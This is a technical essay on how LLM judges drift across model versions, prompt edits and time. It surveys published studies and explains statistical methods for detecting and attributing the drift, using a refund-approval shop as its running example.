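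In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models over 12,000 election questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, at temperature 0. They used fixed snapshots of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but aliases for OpenAI's and Google's models, because an alias points to the version most customers are getting.

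They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far it lay from that question's average answer over the whole period. Several models showed sudden, lasting changes in this distance, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the 2 October change has a known cause. The alias for GPT-4o switched from the May snapshot to the August one that day, and the change appeared only in GPT-4o's answers.

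The step on 3 September is harder to explain, because it appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was pinned. When asked how men and women would vote, it had usually replied that nobody could predict this accurately, but from that day it tended to apologise first. Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their services on the same day in ways that affected the same kinds of questions. Cen and colleagues mention in a footnote that they switched to a different Perplexity model in their own software on 3 September. If they also edited something else that day, such as an instruction shared by all the models, that edit may have caused the step. They do not say so, and this is only an inference from the dates. A team that finds a sudden change in its judge should check its own release history before blaming the provider.

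The method also misses a sudden change in a model's answers halfway through the study, because the average then lies midway between the old and new answers, and both are equally far from it. A change near the middle, such as the one on 24 September, will look smaller than an equal one near either end. Like Vasilyev's curve, the measure doesn't show the direction of a change.

The longest of these studies, *Changing Tunes*, did find a direction to the drift. For this 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Nogueira and colleagues sent 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, and the models increasingly hedged. The shifts often coincided with new releases, so the versions were not fixed, and much of the drift probably came from switching between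 models rather than from changes within any one of them. A customer who uses an alias would still experience this as drift. The increase in hedging resembles the three changes in Vasilyev's data, which were all toward caution. Neither study tested approvals, so this doesn't establish that judges in general are becoming more reluctant to commit themselves.

How often such changes happen depends on the provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services every hour for over four months. It detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, but about two per service per year at the provider Fireworks.

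### People who judge the same models

Human judges can also drift over months, and the largest record of this comes from people judging language models. Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, either dated snapshots or models with published weights.

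For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over the whole period it averaged 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking of the models barely moved in 2024, even though voters became stricter about what counted as an acceptable answer. When they chose one answer, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January.

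A change in who was voting doesn't fully explain the trend. Among identifiers that voted over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. An identifier is a network address, so it may cover several people. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make the next vote harsher, which argues against a quick contrast effect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu favour the explanation that people slowly get used to better AI and expect more.

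The models were fixed, but visitors wrote new prompts every day and the models wrote new answers. If the prompts became harder, unchanged models would fail more often. Controls for language, subject and difficulty lowered the trend only to 1.63 points a month, and it was still 1.30 on easy English prompts with a single question. The data contain no text, so nobody can check whether the remaining prompts were comparable. The average strength of the models on the site also rose almost linearly over time, so its effect is impossible to separate from that of anything else that grew over those months.

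These judges drifted toward rejection, the opposite of what people fear from an LLM judge. A pinned model with a fresh context can't get used to better answers in this way, because it keeps nothing from one case to the next. The risk for the shop is that its staff may drift. Suppose it checks the judge every month against new staff verdicts, and the staff become stricter by 1.7 points a month. After a year, an unchanged judge will appear about 20 points more lenient than it did at the start. A reference set avoids this because its human labels are frozen.

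Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a similar correction. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in harshness from pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This correction works when the drift is common to all the items judged, but it would not remove a change that affected only one kind of item, such as claims about late deliveries.

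### What a working judge's records would have to contain

None of these studies followed a judge that approves or denies real cases. Vasilyev's chatbots scored policies, GPT-4o solved a physics problem, and the election and political studies collected opinions and facts. The two grading studies from 2023 come closest, but they used a model that is now several generations old. They show that verdicts can change from one month to the next, but not whether a moderation system, a code reviewer or a claims judge in daily use approves more cases in its twelfth month than in its first.

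The approval rate from such a system would be a start, but it would not be enough, because opposing changes can cancel out. On Chatbot Arena, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The share barely changed because the models had become much better while the voters had become much harsher. In the same way, a refund judge's approval rate could stay at 60% for a year while the claims got stronger and the judge got stricter.

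To separate the two, the shop would need to record the date and hour of each request along with the verdict, the exact prompt (including any past cases it added), and the model version that the service reported. It should also note when it edits the policy or its own software, which would have settled the question about 3 September, and collect regular verdicts on its reference set.

Repeated testing has to start early, because once a provider has moved an alias or retired a snapshot, no later test can recover the verdicts the old model would have given. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that researchers typically can't go back and see what a model would have answered last month, and it calls for systems that put the same questions to models every day or every week.

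## Replacing the judge with a new version

When the shop replaces its judge on purpose, it can give both versions the same requests while both are still available, so a change in the mix of cases can't explain any difference between their judgements.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, applied this method to two kinds of upgrade. For upgrades to a larger model, they used Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For upgrades to a newer release, they used MiniMax's M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7. The judges chose the better of two answers on three datasets and graded 200 single answers on a fourth.

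Most upgrades did not clearly improve agreement with the reference labels. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, and also raised its agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena. These were the only two significant gains in 18 comparisons of neighbouring models. No MiniMax release changed accuracy on the paired answers by more than 2.2 percentage points. On a third dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was right on 77% of pairs and the smallest on 78%.

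Better judges were still biased, though less so. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, with the newest MiniMax model at the top of that range. Yang and colleagues also measured bias toward length by padding answers with harmless text. This bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

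As with batches, two judges can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. In most of this study the judge chooses between two answers, so there is no approval rate to show whether a new judge is more lenient.

### Measuring a change in severity

Sunkavalli's audit of twelve judges on Brazilian practice essays can. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, and had each judge score every essay three times. Besides comparing each judge's average with the human scores, Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which separates a judge's severity from the quality of the essays:

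log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k.

P_k is the probability that a sub-score falls in category k, θ is the quality of the essay, and α is the severity of the judge. δ is the difficulty of the writing skill being scored, ρ is the effect of the run, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching category k from the one below. Both methods rank the judges in the same order of severity.

The audit also measured halo, where a general impression of an essay influences all its sub-scores. Once the statistical model accounts for quality and severity, the remaining errors in a judge's sub-scores should be unrelated. If they rise and fall together, the judge may be showing halo. A first comparison suggested that the judges showed more halo than trained human raters, but a later check on the same essays and criteria found no sign of this. In a test of six judges, scoring each skill in a separate prompt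 cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

To test five version changes, Sunkavalli took the difference between the old and new scores for each essay and reversed the signs at random many times. If the versions were equally severe, the real average difference should look like the shuffled ones. All five changes were larger than chance would explain, even after allowing for five tests:

| Version change | Change in average score (0–1,000 scale) | Change in agreement with human scores, 90% interval |
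|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

Sonnet became more lenient with one release and much stricter with the next. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, so some of the changes could come from the serving software rather than the models' weights.

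*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports similarly mixed results for judges of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2 gave higher scores than the versions they replaced, and DeepSeek's stronger model gave higher scores than its cheaper one. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and Gemma 4 appeared stricter than Gemma 3, though that difference could be due to chance. Across the two studies, five replacements raised the average score and five lowered it, so there is no sign that newer judges are generally more lenient.

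Whether a new version is more lenient can also depend on what it is scoring. Qwen 3.6 was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient than Qwen 3.5 on proposals, but showed no clear change on code. A shop that uses a model to decide refunds therefore can't predict from a study of essay scoring whether a new version will approve more of them.

### Why rank agreement hides the change

Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which a new version of the judge is more or less severe than the old one but agrees with human scores just as closely. Sunkavalli measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A version change counted as silent drift only if the severity shift exceeded the chance threshold and the 90% interval for the change in kappa lay entirely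 within ±0.02.

Every pair met the first condition and failed the second. In four of the five, the interval excluded zero, so agreement had changed too. The prediction therefore failed as a general rule, but two cases are less clear, because the Opus interval missed the limit by only 0.001 and the Llama interval is too wide to show whether agreement changed.

Whether a team notices a change also depends on the measure it uses. Kappa compares the actual scores, while a correlation stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but the correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.53. A team that monitored only the correlation would have seen a slight improvement while the average score fell by 133 points.

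A small invented example shows what this can do to a pass rate. Suppose the new judge gives each of ten essays exactly 50 points less than the old one, and the pass mark is 600:

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old judge** | 720 | 690 | 660 | 640 | 620 | 610 | 580 | 550 | 500 | 450 |
| **New judge** | 670 | 640 | 610 | 590 | 570 | 560 | 530 | 500 | 450 | 400 |

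Both judges rank the essays in the same order and correlate equally with any set of human scores, but the old judge passes six essays and the new one passes three. The new judge passes only the essays that the old judge scored at 650 or more, so the drop in the pass rate depends on how many essays the old judge scored just above the pass mark. Lowering the pass mark to 550 would let the same six essays pass.

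### What a correction can repair

Real judges don't shift every score by the same amount, so a correction works less well. Sunkavalli applied a 600-point pass mark to scores from Nova Lite, which averaged 148 points below the human reference. At that mark, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's.

Sunkavalli then took 100 essays with human scores, calculated the judge's average error on them, and subtracted that error from its scores on 400 other essays. Over 200 random splits of the essays, the share wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, while the share wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so the total share of wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%. Some of the remaining 26% may be due to errors in the human scores, because those came from websites where students practise for the exam.

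Most of the benefit came from the first ten human-scored essays. Across the judges, the typical error (root mean square) was 191 points without correction, 167 after a correction based on ten essays, and 160 with 100 essays. Fitting a straight line instead of a single offset lowered the error to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178, because it fitted accidental features of the sample.

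The correction did much better at keeping averages comparable. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the essays were equally good. Correcting each version's scores with 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and in 95% of trials the remaining error was within 13 points.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* separates three changes that can follow a replacement: all scores may move together, the order of the items may change, or the judge may stop distinguishing between items. An offset corrects only the first. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of the proposals but 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so any single offset would widen the gap between the two judges on one of these groups.

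Mistral Small 3.2 lost most of the old version's ability to distinguish between proposals. It gave 93% of them the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one. No correction to the scores can recover the lost differences. With the new version, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, but 38% also changed between two runs of the old version. On code, the new version used the scale normally but was much more lenient than the old one.

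### Why more votes do not fix a biased judge

Averaging repeated runs reduces noise but leaves constant bias, or as Sunkavalli puts it, "replication sharpens a biased estimate". For example, a judge might score 150 points too low, with a standard deviation of 43 between runs, which is about the average in the audit. Averaging 25 runs would narrow the 95% interval from about 170 points wide to 34, but the interval would still be centred 150 points too low.

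The audit's figures show that averaging more runs would barely reduce Sonnet 4.6's error. Its typical error was 243 points when Sunkavalli averaged three runs. If its noise matched the panel's average, unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 242. Correcting for its average bias of 189 points would reduce it to about 153.

A jury takes the majority verdict of several runs or several judges. This works well when the voters make mistakes independently, but when Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly, it usually made the same mistake each time. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

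One way to predict a jury's accuracy is to assume that the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item according to a beta distribution, whose spread depends on the correlation between votes. If a judge is right 70% of the time, five independent votes would raise its accuracy to 84%, but five votes with a correlation of 0.7 would raise it only to 71%. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 7.8 percentage points, while those that included the correlation were typically wrong by 0.8.

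Using different models helps less than the number of judges suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. The effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited panel with the same correlation would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

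The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best member required the human labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same problem on another task, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

A panel of judges could still reduce the effect of a version change. If the shop used nine judges that approve or deny requests by majority vote and replaced one of them, the outcome could change only for requests on which the other eight split four to four. None of these studies tested this, and the shop would pay for nine judgements per request.

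### Editing the judge's prompt

The shop can also change its judge by editing the prompt while keeping the same model. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu had ChatGPT score the same eight saved Gemini outputs under three versions of the judge's prompt. The average score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. The judge found that all eight outputs lacked the required structure under the first prompt, and that none did under the other two. Anyone comparing scores from before and after the prompt changed would have concluded that Gemini had improved, but eight outputs are too few to show how common such jumps are.

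Smaller edits also change judgements, but by less. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Each judge answered under both wordings and then repeated both, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurs even without rewording. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most of all when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. The results don't show whether any wording made judges more lenient.

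The effect of a prompt also depends on the model version. When *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reworded the scoring instructions, Mistral Small 3.2 recovered part of its range of scores, while the previous version hardly changed. In Sunkavalli's audit, rewording the English instructions considerably changed the judges' order of severity, but rewording the Portuguese ones left it nearly the same. A correction the shop calculates with one prompt may therefore be wrong for the next, so an edited prompt needs the same tests as a new model.

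### How to switch

Pinning a snapshot lets the shop choose when to switch, but only until the provider retires that snapshot.

Before switching, the shop can run both judges on a representative set of requests, as OpenAI recommends, while the old judge still makes the real decisions. The set should include clear approvals, clear denials and ordinary requests, and the shop should run some of them through each judge more than once to measure its noise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* suggests checking first whether the new judge still separates good items from bad ones, then whether it ranks them differently by more than noise would explain, and only then whether all the scores have shifted. About 24 well-chosen items were usually enough for these checks when the new judge worked properly.

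Small test sets can understate a change. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made different acceptance decisions on 12.5% of 48 test proposals, but on 33% of a larger set of 220. An adjustment fitted on the 48 reduced the disagreement on the larger set to 19%. In Sunkavalli's audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five severity shifts at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100. Approvals and denials carry less information than scores. If 20% of the shop's verdicts flip between judges, the shop needs about 630 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point net shift.

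If the new judge mainly shifts the scores, the shop can re-estimate the cut-off, but it must choose whether to match the old judge's approval rate or the staff's. If the old judge approved 60% of the test requests and the staff approved 50%, matching the old judge preserves its leniency, while matching the staff lowers the approval rate on the day of the switch. A judge that answers only "approve" or "deny" has no cut-off to adjust, so the shop would have to ask it for scores or edit its prompt, and then repeat the comparison.

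The shop can't put off this work until a snapshot is about to be retired. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It announced the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, so nobody can now repeat Sunkavalli's comparison of that model with Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's own service. Bedrock has its own retirement dates, and Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 there after scoring the Portuguese essays but before scoring the English ones.

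OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, but it announced the end of several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots only three months ahead, on 14 October 2026. One of these is the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o that Tschisgale and Wulff queried for three months. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep the old version for as long as it has suitable hardware.

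Sometimes a judge is retired without a successor. Perspective API, a widely used automatic scorer of toxic comments, will close after 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) report that the API's model changed periodically without version numbers or disclosure, so its old scores may not be comparable with each other. Users who have saved human labels can calibrate a replacement against those labels instead of the old scores.

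## Detecting drift and finding its source

The shop's judge approved 60% of refund requests in March and 65% in June. Either the requests or the judge changed, and the approval rate alone can't show which. The shop may rewrite a working prompt if it wrongly blames the judge, but if it wrongly blames the requests, it will keep paying refunds that it would have denied in March.

An easy first check is to hold the mix of requests constant. The shop calculates June's approval rate for each kind of request, then averages those rates, weighting each kind by its share of March's requests. In the example of the careless courier, the adjusted rate stays at 60%, because the judge treated each kind of claim as before. The check fails when the requests within a kind change. If customers start to attach better photographs, the judge will rightly approve more breakage claims, and the adjusted rate will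 rise just as it would if the judge had become more lenient.

Comparing the judge with new staff decisions doesn't show whether the judge has changed either, because agreement also depends on the mix of claims. Suppose an unchanged judge agrees with staff on 95% of simple claims and 75% of disputed ones. If disputed claims grow from a fifth of the queue to half, agreement falls from 91% to 85%. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this "judge drift", although the judge's policy hasn't changed. Their software rewrites the judge's prompt when the judge's average error over recent human feedback passes a limit. That may be a sensible response to harder cases, but it changes the judge, so any later comparison with March needs a new starting point.

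### Betting that the judge has changed

The shop can separate the two causes by having the judge rescore old items. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* turns this idea into a continuous monitor for a company that uses an LLM judge to track the quality of an AI product. When the scores fall, the company needs to know whether the product or the judge has changed. The shop has the same problem, with incoming requests in place of the product.

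Before monitoring starts, the company collects a reference set, for example 200 items, and freezes the human scores for them. After every fifth live item, its software sends a randomly chosen reference item to the current judge. Because the reference items and their human scores stay the same, only a change in the judge can affect the result, not a change in the live items.

For each re-scoring, the software calculates a gap:

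g = (y − h + 1) / 2,

where y is the judge's score and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1. The formula squeezes the difference between them into the range from 0 to 1, so g is 0.5 when they agree exactly. The software compares g with q, the average gap when the judge first scored the whole set. A judge that has always been more generous than the staff has a high q, and its constant bias doesn't count as drift.

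The software then bets imaginary money that the judge has changed. It starts with 1 unit, chooses a bet size λ before each re-scoring, and afterwards multiplies its money by

- 1 + λ(g − q), if it is betting that the judge has become more lenient, or
- 1 + λ(q − g), if it is betting that the judge has become stricter.

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the average multiplier is 1 and the bet is fair. This is true for any λ that the software chooses without seeing the next score. The software must also keep λ small enough that no single score could make the multiplier negative.

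A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 100 would finish with more than 1 unit on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts and however often someone checks the balance, so statisticians call tests based on it anytime-valid. The balance is an e-value. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a test statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when nothing has changed.

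In a fair game, a typical balance shrinks even though the average balance stays at 1. For instance, a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss turns a balance of 1 into 0.99. In the simulated trials in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), the logarithm of the balance likewise drifts down when the treatment has no effect, and it usually rises when the treatment has one.

Li runs two games for each scoring criterion, one for leniency and one for strictness. With R criteria and a total false-alarm budget of α, the software raises an alarm when any balance reaches

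2R / α.

For five criteria and a 10% limit on the chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100. Each of the ten games has at most a 1% chance of reaching it by luck, so the chance of any false alarm, over any length of time, is at most 10%.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the judge becomes more lenient by 0.06 on the 0–1 scale. The gap formula halves this to 0.03. If the bet size is 1 and there is no noise, each re-scoring multiplies the balance by 1.03. The balance reaches 100 after

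ln 100 / ln 1.03 ≈ 156 re-scorings.

The shop judges 200 requests a day and would re-score 40 old ones, so the alarm would come after about four days.

Noise makes the bet size important, especially if the judge only approves or denies. Suppose that, compared with the staff's verdicts, the judge used to mistakenly approve 10% of the reference set and mistakenly deny another 10%. These figures are now 12.5% and 7.5%, so its approval rate has risen by 5 points. With one criterion, the threshold is only 20. At a bet size of 1, the balance grows by half after each mistaken approval and loses half after each mistaken denial. It typically shrinks despite the drift, because one loss cancels more than one gain. At a bet size of 0.5, it typically grows by 0.6% per re-scoring and reaches 20 after about 475 re-scorings, or 12 days.

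The best bet size depends on how far the judge has drifted, so the shop can't know it in advance. Li's software estimates it from earlier re-scorings by dividing the average change in the gap by the average squared change. The bets stay small while the evidence is weak and grow once a consistent shift appears.

### Attributing the alarm

The company also monitors the live items. In Li's main experiments, a cheap judge scores every item and a stronger judge scores 30% of them. A separate betting process raises an alarm if average quality falls too far for any combination of topic and criterion. The company uses the reference set to check the stronger judge, because everything else relies on that judge.

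A stricter judge gives lower scores to live items as well as reference items, so it can set off both alarms. If the live alarm comes first, the company might blame the product before the reference set has had time to reveal the real cause. Li therefore adds a waiting period of W items after a live alarm:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "none".
- If the reference alarm sounds first, or no more than W items after the live alarm, the verdict is "judge".
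- If the live alarm sounds and the reference alarm doesn't follow in time, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

When both the judge and the product have changed, the intended verdict is "judge". Li reasons that a changed judge can't provide trustworthy evidence about the product. The company has to correct the judge before looking at the product again.

Waiting longer makes the company less likely to blame the product for a change in the judge. It does not raise the 10% limit on false alarms from the reference set, because that limit already covers monitoring of any length. But when the product is at fault, the company finds out later.

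### What the tests found

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers, scored on five criteria, and 1,498 summaries, scored on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the 300th, and Li repeated each test 60 times with different random draws.

The first change was what Li calls a "silent version bump", from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. This is a bigger step than most silent updates, because it replaced the judge with a different and smaller model. The text describes the new judge as more lenient on every criterion, but the detailed results show a slight fall of 0.008 for the correctness of chatbot answers. The other averages rose by 0.02 to 0.07. Detection depended heavily on how much re-scoring Li paid for:

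| Reference items | Re-scorings | Detected on chatbot answers | Detected on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | one per 20 live items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | one per 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | one per 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With the largest budget, the median alarm on chatbot answers came 498 items, or about 100 re-scorings, after the change. None of these runs ended with the change being attributed to the product, but this was an easy test because the live monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

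The second change tested attribution properly. Li kept the same model but told it to give the top score only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when undecided between two. This lowered most average scores, so the live monitor also raised alarms. On chatbot answers, the method correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs with a wait of 300 items, and in 91 with a wait of 50. On summaries, where the strict prompt lowered scores further, it was correct in all 120. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, so a verdict counted as correct still left the company to discover that problem later.

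Too little re-scoring can be worse than none. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 but re-scored only one of 50 reference items for every 20 live ones, the method wrongly attributed the drift to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. A company that relied on that result might have withdrawn a sound product.

The 60 runs are random arrangements of the same scores from the same change of judge, so the counts are weak evidence of how often the method would catch other changes. Li also collected each judge's scores once and reused them, so the runs leave out the noise between repeated judgements.

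In a live service, that noise would affect the baseline q. If two runs of a judge differ on 4.9% of verdicts, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's did in one repeat study, its approval rate from a single pass through 200 items has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The shop might record a baseline one point too low, and an unchanged judge would then keep looking slightly lenient. After enough re-scorings, the betting process would probably raise a false alarm. Averaging ten passes at the start would cut the standard error to about 0.35 points.

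### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Li compared the betting process with a method that *Who Drifted* describes as the industry default, a z-test repeated after every new score. The test measures how many standard errors the average gap in the most recent re-scorings lies from the baseline, and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. On streams in which nothing changed, the z-test raised a false alarm 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries, while the betting process did so 3% of the time. When Li introduced a change, 16 of the z-test's 60 alarms on chatbot answers came before the change.

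The 5% significance level applies to a single test whose timing is chosen in advance. Each additional test is another chance for random variation in the scores to trigger a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates researchers who compare two groups of pupils after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stop at the first significant difference. When there is no real difference, they still find a significant one in 37.6% of trials, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end.

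A hundred independent tests would give at least one false alarm 99% of the time. The figure in that simulation is much lower because each test reuses all the earlier data. If a monitor uses only recent scores, its tests share less data, so it has more independent chances to give a false alarm. That probably helps explain why Li's z-test did even worse.

Calibrating an alarm threshold on stable data can control false alarms, but Li's attempt was much less sensitive. Li used the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from the baseline, and set its threshold using 60 extra streams without drift. The test raised false alarms on 8% of stable chatbot streams and detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash only 8% of the time.

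Anytime-valid tests are also less likely to detect a real difference by a given sample size than a single test planned for that size. In the pupil simulation, with a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a betting process had detected it by 200 pupils per group in 21% of trials, whereas a single test planned for that point would have detected it in 52%. The shop therefore doesn't need an anytime-valid test if it is willing to check on a fixed schedule. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years, but the shop can keep that figure below 5% by dividing the level by twelve. For McNemar's test on old requests, this raises the alarm threshold from 3.84 to about 8.2.

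### What a frozen set misses

A reference set can reveal drift only on the kinds of case it contains. Suppose the shop built its set before it started selling event tickets, and a new model version approves too many requests about cancelled events. The live approval rate rises while the rate on the reference set stays the same, so Li's rule attributes the rise to a change in the requests. Even if tickets made up a tenth of the set, a 30-point rise in their approval rate would raise the overall rate by only 3 points. Li pools all topics because splitting the set by topic would leave fewer re-scorings for each.

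The human labels can also become outdated. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, an old label denying a request made 45 days after purchase is no longer correct. The judge will correctly approve the request and appear to have become lenient. After such a change, the shop has to relabel the affected requests and measure a new baseline.

Fresh cases fill some of these gaps. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors judges that check short explanations of why it recommends a film or series. Every week, at least three people review each of about 300 newly generated explanations. The sample includes explanations that the judges passed at once, passed after revision or rejected, with extra weight on new titles.

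Netflix compares both the judge and each rater with the raters' majority verdict. It raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure. In weeks when the cases are hard and the raters disagree, the allowed range widens, so the difficulty alone doesn't trigger an alert, but a real decline can go unnoticed. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate because there are only three raters.

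The judges stayed within the range throughout a five-week test, so there is no evidence yet of how well the alerts work. Reading the cases was useful in itself. Reviewers noticed, for example, that the judges accepted comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings. The agreement scores hadn't revealed this problem, and fixing it required rewriting the criteria for both people and judges.

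The shop could label a weekly sample of new requests to check whether the judge handles ticket refunds correctly. The sample can't replace the frozen set, because the staff who label it may become stricter over time, as the voters on Chatbot Arena did.

### Watching the model instead of its verdicts

Checking whether the model behind a service has changed at all is much cheaper than re-scoring hundreds of requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does this by sending the prompt "x" and requesting one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's probabilities) of the most likely tokens.

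Tokens' log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding on busy servers. The method therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log probability, and measures how far the averages lie from those of an earlier period. It then uses a permutation test to check whether the difference could be chance. The test mixes the replies from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large.

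The researchers tested the method on small open models that they had altered by known amounts. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights using one training example. Its AUROC for telling altered models from unaltered ones was 0.915 across all the alterations. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A method based on algebra questions had an AUROC of 0.878 and would have cost $332.

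The researchers used a much stricter threshold for raising an alarm in their four-month survey of live services and still found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius, two companies that host other developers' models, said they could not share the details. The method also requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the services available through the marketplace OpenRouter returned.

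In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, much the same team (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later did without them by using "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first token. At temperature 0, most prompts always produce the same first token, but a border input can produce different ones. A very small change to the model can break the tie, so the near-ties that make a judge inconsistent at temperature 0 are also good for detecting changes.

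To find border inputs, the method sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies differ. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a record of the original model. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row with probability 1/4, and does so on all five prompts with probability (1/4)⁵, about 1 in 1,000. A model that gives the same reply all three times on every prompt has therefore probably changed.

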